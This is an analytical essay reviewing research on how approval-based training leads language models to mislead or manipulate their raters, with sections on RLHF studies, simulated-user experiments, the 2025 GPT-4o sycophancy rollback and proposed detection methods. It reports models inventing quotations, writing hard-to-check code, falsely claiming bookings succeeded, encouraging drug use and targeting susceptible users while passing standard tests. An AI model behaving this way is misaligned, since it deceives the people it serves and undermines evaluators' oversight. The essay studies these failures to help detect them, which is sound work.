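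Annotators marked repetition in 1.2 percent of the assertive answers, while the researchers found it in 10.5 percent. For answers with no style instruction, the figures were 3.2 and 5.1 percent. Trust in confident claims doesn't easily explain the larger gap for assertive answers, because a confident tone is no evidence that a text doesn't repeat itself, and spotting repetition takes attention rather than outside knowledge. Annotators may have read the assertive answers less closely, or a good overall impression may have influenced their other judgements. However, the sample was small, and 10.5 percent of it is only about six answers.

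Other results from Hosking and colleagues support the idea that a rater's overall impression of a response affects how they judge its specific qualities. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed annotators a response that the same model had written to a different prompt. Such a response is irrelevant, but its facts are no more likely to be wrong. Annotators still marked these responses more often for factual errors and for self-contradiction. Quality scores also correlated with how assertive an answer seemed (0.68), although good answers may simply sound more assertive.

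A rater's previous task can also change how they judge. Annotators who looked for specific errors before giving an overall score produced scores that tracked nearly every type of error more closely than the scores of people who gave only an overall score. This shows that attention can change how much weight raters give errors. The task directed their attention here, and it remains to be shown that a confident or charming answer can draw it away from errors.

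A later study by Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that phrases such as "I am sure" increased people's trust in a language model's answers, as did longer explanations, even when the longer ones were less accurate. This supports the finding about tone, although the study measured trust rather than the errors raters missed, which Hosking and colleagues counted.

### References as reassurance

References can reassure a rater in a similar way, and checking them takes time. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators assessed answers from four chatbots in three rounds, and two analysts reviewed their work. The evaluators tended to value dense answers and many references, whether or not the sources were credible or relevant. They also asked for more detail than the question required, and one complained that a clear and complete answer was "too brief".

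Gemini answered a question about bus passengers' rights after a delay in 1,551 words, ChatGPT in 914, DeepSeek in 910 and Le Chat in 386. Oliveira and colleagues judged that the quality of Gemini's information didn't match its length, and that dense text and prominent references could create an illusion of validity, though evaluators did not always object.

In the last round, some questions were about things that didn't exist. Gemini described the outcomes of an invented summit on AI and democracy in Brussels, citing credible documents on topics such a summit might have covered. Someone who checked only that the links worked and led to respectable organisations would have found nothing wrong. In another case, Gemini correctly said that a supposed UNESCO charter did not exist but then listed changes as though there were something to compare. None of the evaluators reported the problem.

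In this small qualitative study, all the evaluators and analysts belonged to the research team. The evidence on references is incomplete because the team had to drop the first round's credibility and citation scores after a mistake in preparing the materials. The evaluators were also inconsistent, and sometimes gave low marks to correct answers with good sources.

Oliveira and colleagues report that evaluators relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser, and they describe a growing burden of verification. Demanding answers may have worn the evaluators down, but the study can't show that tiredness caused the shift. The researchers changed the questions and the rating forms between rounds, and reduced the number of questions from ten to seven to six. Any of these changes could have altered the evaluators' behaviour.

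Like length, references could affect a rating in two ways at once. A rater may reasonably prefer an answer with sources, but is also less likely to open all of them if there are ten. The later-item test would detect only effects that last beyond the answer. If references make a rater less wary in general, the next answer should be rated higher even if it has none. The test would miss the effect if references reassure the rater only about the answer they accompany.

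### Flattery and mood

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause of sycophancy in data on human preferences. They found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views, and sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic response over a correct one. These findings don't establish that agreement puts raters in a better mood, since people may also prefer agreement because they think the view is right.

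In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied a broader form of sycophancy, in which a model approves of what the user has done. Across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, even when the user described deception or something illegal. This figure is relative, so if people approved of 40 actions in 100, for example, the models would approve of about 60.

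The technology news site The Decoder describes a case in which someone asked whether they had been wrong to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular answer on Reddit said the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o replied that the person hadn't been wrong and called their intention to clean up "commendable".

Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants to learn how sycophancy affects the general population, because earlier work had focused on people already vulnerable to manipulation or delusion. Even a single interaction with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. In the 2025 preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, participants who used the sycophantic model also rated its responses higher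 in quality, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again than participants who used a non-sycophantic version.

These experiments provide unusually good evidence that an output can change the person who rates it, because the researchers controlled which kind of model people used. However, the change they demonstrate is in how people view their own conflict. A participant who now believes they were in the right has a reason to rate the advice highly, even if they judge everything else as critically as before.

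The content of the advice may alone explain that change. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found that the sycophantic model's outputs were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. A user who doesn't hear the other side lacks information needed to notice that the advice is poor. This is closer to misleading the user about the conflict than to cheering them up.

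Flattery may raise ratings partly by improving the user's mood, but higher scores for quality and trust don't show whether it does. If it does, a flattered user should also rate an unrelated answer, such as one about train times, more generously. According to the theory of mood as information, this effect should shrink if someone first pointed out the source of the good mood. A user who simply likes praise would rate only the flattering answer higher.

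Flattery is also more likely to affect users than paid annotators. The participants were judging responses that approved of them or took their side. A contractor reading a stranger's prompt isn't the one being praised, and may find the praise tiresome. But confidence and length can affect anyone who has to check the answer.

Trust makes the later-item test harder to interpret in a chat. A user who trusts a chatbot more because it took their side may check its next answer less carefully, even on another subject and without any change in mood. They would then rate an unrelated item more generously, although they might be as critical as ever of other sources. A researcher could test for this by also having the user rate a later answer from a model they can't identify. If that answer also got a higher rating, trust in the flattering chatbot couldn't be the reason.

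## Have models trained on approval been found to do this?

In experiments, models trained for approval have become better at convincing people that wrong answers are correct, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that had made it too flattering. There is much less evidence that training teaches a model to change the conditions under which people rate it. The clearest case is a simulation in which a chatbot talked users into things that improved their mood, and so received higher ratings later in the conversation. However, the researchers had programmed the simulation so that a better mood led to higher ratings.

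### Wrong answers that people approved

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. The researchers compared models before and after RLHF, using two tasks where they could tell whether an answer was correct without relying on hurried evaluators.

In the question-answering task, the model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. The passages came from the QuALITY dataset and averaged about 5,000 tokens. Three to five people working without a time limit had decided which answer was correct. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python solution to a problem from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, an average of 34 per problem.

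Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for question answering. One was specific to the task and trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, while the other was general and trained on users' choices on Chatbot Arena. For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by running a few simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward's correlation with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63).

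The evaluators were more skilled than many raters. Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could refer to the passage. Ten computer science and electronics students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. The researchers had already dropped ten recruits from each group after a trial round, some for agreeing blindly with the model and some for apparently using ChatGPT. Those judging answers earned $3 for each correct verdict and $1.50 for each wrong one, which gave them a reason to be careful. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

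| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | False approval rate, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. Between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes on the trained model's outputs, so a few gullible people can't explain the result.

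In question answering, the model misled people through the content of its answers. It invented quotations both before and after training, but evaluators found the later ones more convincing. One evaluator gave economic statistics as a reason for agreeing with an argument about open-access publishing, but the statistics were made up. The model's arguments also became more consistent. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which revealed the mistake.

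The wrong programs were also misleading, since they often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. They were harder to read, with fewer helper functions (small named parts that a reader can check one at a time) and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their own simple tests. In one example, the untrained model's program passed 58 percent of the benchmark's tests and the trained model's program passed only 27 percent. Evaluators easily found the mistake in the untrained model's program because its layout was clear, but they approved the trained model's program.

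### Effort and readability

Wen and colleagues found no sign that evaluators tried less hard with the trained model. Evaluators spent 558 seconds on each program from the trained model and 540 on each from the untrained one. They wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs, and the tests were more varied. On the questions, they used the full three minutes for both versions.

These figures count against the idea that the outputs made people careless. So does the fact that every evaluator judged both versions, since someone who was tired in general should have done worse on both.

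Time is a rough measure of effort, though, because a tired person can stare at a program for nine minutes without taking much in. On the questions, the evaluators were already using all their time, so the figures couldn't have shown whether the trained model's arguments took longer to check. On the programs, they were already using nine of their ten minutes, which left little room for an increase.

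The results fit a different change in conditions, also seen in the example of the seven-hundred-word answer about lisinopril. Tangled code takes longer to understand, so an evaluator who works just as hard understands less of the program and can check less of it within the time limit.

But training can't have favoured tangled code for its effect on evaluators, because neither a person nor a reward model read the programs during training. The reward depended only on two tests, which a tidy program could pass as easily as a messy one, so the loss of readability must have been a by-product of something else. The programming experiment therefore shows both misleading content and changed conditions, but it doesn't show training rewarding the change in conditions. To show that, the researchers would have had to train the next version of the model on these evaluators' verdicts, which would have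 rewarded tangled code when it hid mistakes.

Wen and colleagues also trained comparison models on true correctness instead of the stand-ins for human approval. These models became more accurate, and the false approval rate rose much less. Evaluators often marked themselves unsure about the answers, because training had rewarded the right choice without improving the argument for it. On programs, evaluators' confidence became a better guide to whether their judgments were right. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the harm.

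The other test used a probe, a small program that tries to classify a model's behaviour from its internal activity. Earlier researchers had used one to detect faulty code from "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to write such code when a trigger appears in the prompt. That probe scored 99.3 percent on a measure where guessing gives 50. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF. One possible reason is that this model had no internal marker of deception to find, but a failed probe can't rule one out. The model had learned to produce programs that pass easy tests, which doesn't require it to distinguish honest programs from deceptive ones.

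### Was the training realistic?

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious problems in the code behind the question-answering results. The training software cut each story to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, it judged that 86 to 88 percent of the questions had become unanswerable. The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, without any of the story.

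The model usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so the model could only learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

They then retrained using the general reward and a newer model (Llama 3.1) that reasoned before answering, and gave both the model and the reward model the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and reward rose with it. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it no longer fell as reward rose, so the original pattern also depended on something besides the missing text.

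*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's team. They say that many companies still shorten texts during training, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate real people who don't have time to check every answer against a long article.

This defence makes the experiment more relevant to rating conditions in one respect. A reward model that never sees the story resembles a rater who never has time to open it, and training against such a rater rewards persuasion. But this is an extreme version of time pressure, since even the evaluators with three minutes could look up a passage. The researchers also imposed the condition from the start, so the model's outputs did not cause it. The original paper presented its training as standard practice without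 mentioning either choice.

The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, and they retrained the model in only one of the three settings. In programming, they found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. The token limit could favour dense code, which might explain the tangled programs. Even so, they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws accounted for most of the programming result.

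Whatever produced the outputs, the evaluators' mistakes are good evidence that people with only a few minutes to check will miss errors in a persuasive argument or a tangled program. It is much less clear how often ordinary RLHF produces such outputs, especially for question answering.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports higher ratings alongside less honest language. After RLHF, more than 80 percent of a model's responses got the top score of 5, which the paper reports as a 48 percent increase. On a benchmark about advising shoppers, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). These are all forms of misleading content, and the experiment did not test whether they changed the evaluators' state.

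### A chatbot that changes how its users feel

Carroll also co-led the experiment that comes closest to training a model to change its raters. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. A language model played the user, and a language model also scored each reply from 1 to 10 as that user would. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process with the new version. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe.

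| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants support for a harmful habit or plan | To encourage it, even when it involved drugs, theft or violence |
| Booking assistance | Wants a ticket and can't see that the booking has failed | To say the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Action advice | Is unsure about trying something harmful | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
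| Political questions | Has strong political views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model had shown almost none of it outside the action-advice setting. In therapy talk and political questions, the behaviour was in the content of the chatbot's replies, which gave users the agreement they already wanted before it responded.

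In one conversation from the action-advice setting, a user under stress at work asks whether online bingo is a safe way to relax or might lead to worse gambling. After the chatbot replies, another model estimates how likely the user now is to play, and the simulation uses that estimate to decide at random whether they do. The user then returns and tells the chatbot what they decided and how it felt, and the chatbot replies again. The scoring model's instructions describe the user as emotional and as someone who rates replies according to how they feel. The researchers designed the simulation so that users who took the harmful action enjoyed it.

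Training used the average score over both replies, so the first reply's reward depended partly on the user's later mood. Suppose a cautious reply about bingo scores 7, the user doesn't play, and the next reply scores 6, for an average of 6.5. A reply that leaves out the risks might score only 6, but if the user plays, enjoys it and gives the next reply a 9, the average is 7.5. Training on the first score alone would have favoured the cautious reply.

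The trained chatbot greatly increased the share of users who took the harmful action. It misled users by leaving out the risks, and it also changed the conditions of the next rating, because taking the action changed their mood. The next reply could then score higher without being misleading itself.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setting is unrealistic, since harmful actions don't reliably cheer people up. A more important limitation for the argument about raters is that the instructions told the simulated users to let their feelings affect their ratings. Research on whether people do this has given mixed results. The experiment is therefore evidence about the last step, how ratings shape the trained model. If mood does affect ratings, and training gives a reply credit for later turns, even a small model can quickly learn to exploit that effect.

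In booking assistance, the chatbot learned to claim falsely that a booking had succeeded, which is plainly misleading content. It also learned to change the rater in a less obvious way, by raising doubts about the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York. A user who no longer wants to go has little reason to mind not having a ticket. The doubts hide the failed booking, but they also change what the user wants from the chatbot, and so the standard by which they rate it.

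In theory, the incentive for this kind of influence grows when training optimises for rewards further in the future. Williams and colleagues trained models on conversations of up to ten turns but did not see much more harmful behaviour than with one or two. Training on longer conversations was unstable, so they attribute the result to the training method and don't find it reassuring.

### Finding the users who are easiest to influence

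Most people with a gambling problem would not approve of a therapist encouraging it, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy-talk experiment with a population in which only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2 percent did, the chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving the other 98 percent appropriate advice.

It could tell them apart by notes about each user, like those a chatbot with a memory might keep. The notes described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In one pair of examples, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked whether to take some to get through his shifts. The chatbot told him to take a small hit when the notes described him as relying too much on its guidance, but suggested exercise and meditation when they described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

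In another version, half the users were susceptible, and the only clue in the notes was their favourite colour, red for the susceptible users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to tell the two groups apart even faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility. When the researchers removed all differences between the opening messages, it had to work out who was susceptible from the conversation and made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent of those with other users.

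This is misleading content aimed at particular people. It doesn't show that the chatbot changed the conditions under which people rated it, because the susceptible users were already willing to reward bad advice. In a real product, however, a chatbot that had learned to recognise lonely or tired users from their messages could save its most flattering replies for them, without making anyone lonelier or more tired.

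Paid annotators are harder to target because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its output. It can only learn tactics that work on annotators in general. However, an annotator who has a long conversation with the model before rating it reveals some information about themselves.

Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. Even if every conversation with the susceptible 2 percent went wrong, a developer looking at all conversations would find problems in only one out of fifty. The chatbot trained on this population scored the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

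### Removing bad examples with an LLM judge

An outside reader can easily see that nobody should tell a recovering addict to take drugs, however highly the addict rates the advice. Williams and colleagues therefore had an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried giving the judge a simple instruction, a long list of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. In a fourth version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do.

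Filtering often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed most of the obviously harmful conversations, but training on the borderline ones that remained could still produce a harmful chatbot. In action advice and booking assistance, the judge also missed many of the subtler problems.

The booking result was the most troubling. Filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead. The researchers had told the judge that users couldn't see the error messages and that hiding an error was deceptive, but this didn't help much.

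A judge can recognise a false claim more easily than a discouraging remark about the weather. If the judge removes false claims but the ratings still reward replies that hide a failure, training favours hiding it in ways the judge can't recognise. Filtering for bad content could therefore push a model towards influencing its raters without making false statements, for example by changing their mood or expectations.

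Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data also worked poorly. The therapy chatbot remained harmful even when these examples made up three quarters of the data. Its scores on the standard tests improved, though, so a developer relying on them would have thought the problem was shrinking.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

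The update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked useful on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI noted that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift. It also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that it did so generally.

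Users' approval then helped the update pass its final checks. OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and compared their thumbs up and thumbs down, their choices between responses, and how they used the product. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. It decided to go ahead, which it later called the wrong decision.

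These checks could reward effects that training on single replies would miss. A version that makes users fonder of it over several days may get more thumbs up and return visits, and so be more likely to be released. Selection similarly favoured investing in later rewards in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. OpenAI's account doesn't show that this happened with GPT-4o, only that its release process made it possible.

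The episode is good evidence that user ratings can help make a commercial model more sycophantic, although OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a test that separated their effects. The content of the model's replies clearly changed. Fuelling anger or reinforcing negative emotions would also change a user's state, but OpenAI published no measurements of how users felt or whether their feelings affected their ratings. People may have liked the replies simply because the replies agreed with them.

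OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead. By the earlier argument about time horizons, this could also reward slower kinds of influence, such as making users more attached to the chatbot.

### How far the results apply to current models

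The models in these experiments were already small when the researchers trained them. Wen's team used models with 7 billion parameters, and most of Williams and colleagues' results come from one with 8 billion. Williams's team also found large increases in harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion. The behaviour is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one model, but these results are only weak evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026.

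Greater ability reduces one part of the incentive, because false approvals add less to a model's overall approval when it makes fewer mistakes. Chandna and colleagues measured the starting accuracy of Wen's programming model at about 35 percent. With 65 percent of programs wrong, an 18-point rise in the false approval rate adds about 12 points of approval, most of the 14.3-point increase Wen's team reported. If a current model got 95 percent of the same problems right, the same rise would add less than 1 point. The retrained question-answering model is also consistent with this, since it learned to answer correctly once it was able to. The older results are therefore a better guide to tasks at the limit of a model's ability than to easy ones.

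Making a model more capable doesn't remove the incentive when raters want something other than a correct answer. A user who hopes to hear that they were right in an argument will probably prefer a reply that says so, however capable the model is. GPT-4o was far more capable than the models in either experiment, yet its users' ratings still appear to have made it more flattering.

The manipulative replies in Williams and colleagues' experiments arose from random variation in what the chatbots wrote. A model that writes better and understands people better is likely to produce more kinds of effective persuasion for training to strengthen. Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective for the same reason. A model also has some influence over what people compare. *Alignment Tampering* (2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, found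 that a model's outputs can skew the preference data that developers use to train it.

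## How could developers detect it?

Developers commonly judge ratings by how often raters agree and by how well a reward model predicts ratings left out of its training. Both measures can look good even when every rater has shifted in the same direction. To find such a shift, developers have to deliberately vary the conditions or compare the ratings with ones given under different conditions. Testing only the finished model is a poor substitute, because a probe failed to flag the misleading programs described earlier and standard sycophancy tests missed a chatbot that manipulated 2 percent of its users.

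### Why agreement and held-out accuracy can miss it

Two raters who each prefer a correct answer 73 percent of the time will agree 61 percent of the time. If a deadline reverses their preference, so that each picks the correct answer only 27 percent of the time, they will still agree 61 percent of the time.

A shared bias can make ratings more consistent. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020) tested the effect of an anchor, a value that people see before they give their own rating. People who saw an anchor gave ratings closer to it, and their ratings were generally more consistent than those of people who didn't.

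When a change in conditions does reduce agreement, an overall figure can hide the drop. The Setswana annotators' agreement fell to 0.60 by the last batch, but Abdulmumin and colleagues point out that agreement across the whole project was 0.76, which counts as "excellent" by the usual convention.

Held-out accuracy can miss bias because, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note, held-out ratings from the same affected raters contain the same bias. In the earlier lisinopril example, hurried raters gave three quarters of the labels and the correct answer won 47 percent of comparisons. A reward model that favours the wrong answer would match 53 percent of held-out ratings from the same mix of raters, and one that favours the correct answer would match 47 percent. On ratings from rested people, the figures would be 27 and 73 percent. A developer who relied on held-out accuracy would therefore choose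 the worse reward model. Accuracy is also a rough measure of random errors, as the experiment with reversed labels showed.

Attention checks, which are easy questions meant to catch people who aren't reading, can miss raters whose accuracy falls. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, examined records of 2,571 people who each labelled 200 small pictures and answered ten attention checks. Eighteen people's accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first hundred pictures and the second, but nine of them passed the checks. Other people stayed accurate on the same pictures, so harder pictures didn't cause the drops.

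Those 18 workers were only 0.7 percent of the workforce, and chance may explain some of the smaller drops. They were also fairly easy to find, because the pictures had known answers and nearly everyone else got them right. If everyone had gotten worse at the same time on a task without known answers, developers would have had nothing to compare them with.

### An experiment with fixed items

Developers could avoid this problem with a larger version of the later-item test described earlier. They would randomly assign each rater a block of outputs from model A or model B, with the same prompts, deadline and interface. Everyone would then rate the same set of items, which come from neither model and concern other topics. A difference between the two groups' ratings of these items, if too large to be chance, would show that the block had changed the conditions of rating.

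Earlier studies give good reason to expect that the items a person has already seen have some effect on how they rate the next one. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) found in three datasets that a poor item could raise or lower the next item's score. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues) also found that annotators' judgements depended on the order in which they saw items.

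*Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) reports an experiment in which 240 workers scored five items, with two workers randomly assigned to each of the 120 possible orders. The two worst items got lower scores when they came later, and the best item got somewhat higher ones. Workers may have avoided extreme scores until they had seen the full range of items. The block experiment would test whether one language model's outputs affect raters differently from another's, which none of these studies did.

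The best fixed items would pair a correct answer with a longer one that contains a planted error. Developers could use a pilot to pick pairs on which raters split about evenly, because close judgments are the easiest to change. If 50 percent of the raters who had read model A's outputs chose the longer answer, and 53 percent of those who had read model B's did, model B's outputs would have made raters slightly more inclined to favor longer answers.

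The developer also has to decide what to hold constant in the blocks. If each block has twenty answers and model B writes longer ones, its block will take longer to read, and that extra work is part of its effect on raters. Giving both groups thirty minutes instead would test whether model B's writing is more tiring per minute. To isolate a single feature, the developer could use one model's answers in both blocks and add padding, praise or confident phrases to one set.

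If model B's block drives the most tired raters to quit, measuring only those who remain will understate how tiring it was. Paying people to finish would help, and the developer should report how many people left each group.

### How many ratings it would take

Suppose the developer wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (80 percent power) at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. If the true shares are p₁ and p₂, the number of ratings needed in each group is about

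(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For 50 and 53 percent, this gives about 4,350 ratings per group if each comes from a different person. Ratings from the same person tend to be alike, so each adds less information. If each person gives ten ratings with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the developer needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many ratings, or about 8,300 per group from 830 people.

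| Shares in the two groups | Ratings per group, one per person | Ratings per group, ten per person |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 51% | 39,000 | 75,000 |
| 50% and 53% | 4,350 | 8,300 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 730 |

Asking each person for more ratings helps only up to a point. If the correlation between ratings from the same person is 0.1, detecting the 3-point difference takes at least 435 people per group, however many items each person rates. The effect of the block could also fade over a long series of fixed items.

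The cost is modest for a large developer. If 1,660 people spend half an hour on the block and another half hour on ten three-minute comparisons, paying them $15 an hour costs about $25,000. Individual OpenAI projects have involved more than six times as many people.

### What a null result would leave open

If the two groups of 830 gave identical results, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −2 to +2 points. The experiment would rule out a 3-point difference on these items, but not a 1-point difference. A 1-point shift in evenly split ratings could still lead the trained model to give the favoured kind of answer 60 percent of the time, according to the earlier formula with a drift penalty β of 0.1.

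A null result would not rule out an effect that both models share. If both models' outputs were equally tiring, the two groups' ratings would match even though both had shifted. A third group that rated the fixed items without reading a block first would reveal this. Opposite effects within a block can also cancel out, for instance if some outputs make raters stricter and others make them more lenient.

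Because the experiment tests raters on later items, it can't detect an effect that ends with the answer that caused it, such as a long answer leaving raters less time to check for errors. To measure that effect, the developer would have to plant the same error in a long and a short version of an answer and compare how often raters catch it. A half-hour experiment with paid annotators also wouldn't rule out effects on users who talk to a chatbot for months.

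A positive result would show that the outputs affected raters in a way that changed their ratings. It wouldn't show what caused the change or that training rewards this carryover. To test for tiredness, the developer could give a random half of each group a break before the fixed items. If the difference between the groups disappeared among raters who took the break, tiredness would be a plausible cause, although a change in mood or standards might also fade during a break.

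### What ordinary logs can show

Rating platforms often record when someone submits each label, so developers can look for warning signs without running an experiment. The simplest measure is how long a rater spends on each item. If that time falls, the rater may have become careless or may have become faster with practice. Among the Setswana annotators, speed had no clear relationship with agreement.

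If the interface randomly decides which answer appears on the left, a long run of choices for the same side can show that a rater is clicking without reading. But a careful rater making 100 comparisons also has about a 9 percent chance of choosing the same side ten or more times in a row, so about 900 of 10,000 careful raters would do so by chance.

Drift within a session is more informative if the queue contains items with known answers. Mou and colleagues found several patterns that an average over the whole session would obscure. One person was almost perfect for about 120 pictures and then got much worse. Another fell to about 15 percent accuracy for a short stretch and recovered. A third improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered.

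To connect drift to a model, developers would need to compare raters who had read outputs from different models. Suppose raters accept 20 percent of planted errors at the start of a shift. After four hours with model A they accept 24 percent, and after four hours with model B they accept 32 percent. If the developer assigned raters to models at random, the additional 8 points are evidence that model B's outputs affected them. Without random assignment, the difference could have another cause, such as model B's raters working the night shift.

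Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest further ways to use logs when nobody has measured raters' states. Timestamps show the length of a session and the gaps between judgements. The share of disturbing prompts among a rater's recent items roughly measures their exposure to distressing content. A sudden change in many raters' labels might coincide with a new model version, new instructions or a change in vendor policy. Their hypothesis would lose support if labels stayed stable after accounting for topic, model version and instructions.

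### The rater-state audit

Their own hypothesis is that raters under sustained psychological strain come to prefer answers that acknowledge emotion at once, validate the user unconditionally, mirror the user's feelings and delay practical advice. They call this style "survival level emotional authenticity" and make five predictions about it.

| Prediction | What a test requires |
|---|---|
| P1. Raters prefer unconditional validation more as their exposure to distressing content accumulates | Private records of individual raters |
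| P2. The style is strongest in answers about trauma and loneliness, and weakest in answers to neutral questions | Outputs from public models |
| P3. Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts | Models with known differences in their raters' conditions |
| P4. On prompts about distress, affected models validate more for each piece of practical advice | The same |
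| P5. On prompts where a model might either refuse or offer support, affected models offer support more often | The same |

The audit measures the style of a model's answers. It uses 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and collects at least five answers to each. Software counts features such as validating phrases, hedges and references to professional help. One measure adds one to the number of validating sentences and one to the number of redirecting sentences, then divides the first total by the second. An answer with four validating sentences and one that suggests a helpline would score 5/2, or 2.5.

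Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot with three successive versions of Tülu 3, a publicly available model. The pilot can properly test only one of the five predictions, P2, and even a positive result would not identify the cause. A company might produce the same pattern by deliberately training its model to comfort grieving people. GPT-4o also supplied preference ratings for Tülu's training, so the pilot could detect a style passed on from an LLM judge without showing that human strain had created it. A negative result would apply only to these versions of one model.

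The hypothesis is therefore untested. P1 comes closest to addressing rating conditions, but it concerns strain from the work and from disturbing material, much of which comes from the prompts. To study the influence of outputs, a developer could run the same analysis with a different kind of exposure, such as the number of long or flattering answers a rater has read that day. The developer would still need an experiment to test whether any correlation is causal, because raters who see more of these answers may also get different tasks.

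### Repeated and reworded items

Developers could also ask people the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend hiding repeats in the queue, rewording some items without changing their meaning, and reversing the order of the two answers in a comparison. They tried the first two checks on existing datasets but only proposed the third.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. To check the effect of rewording, they compared each person's ratings on three pairs of prompts that meant much the same thing. In 16.7 percent of cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 5 percent for a harmless pair about executives' education and 24 percent for a pair about nuclear reactors.

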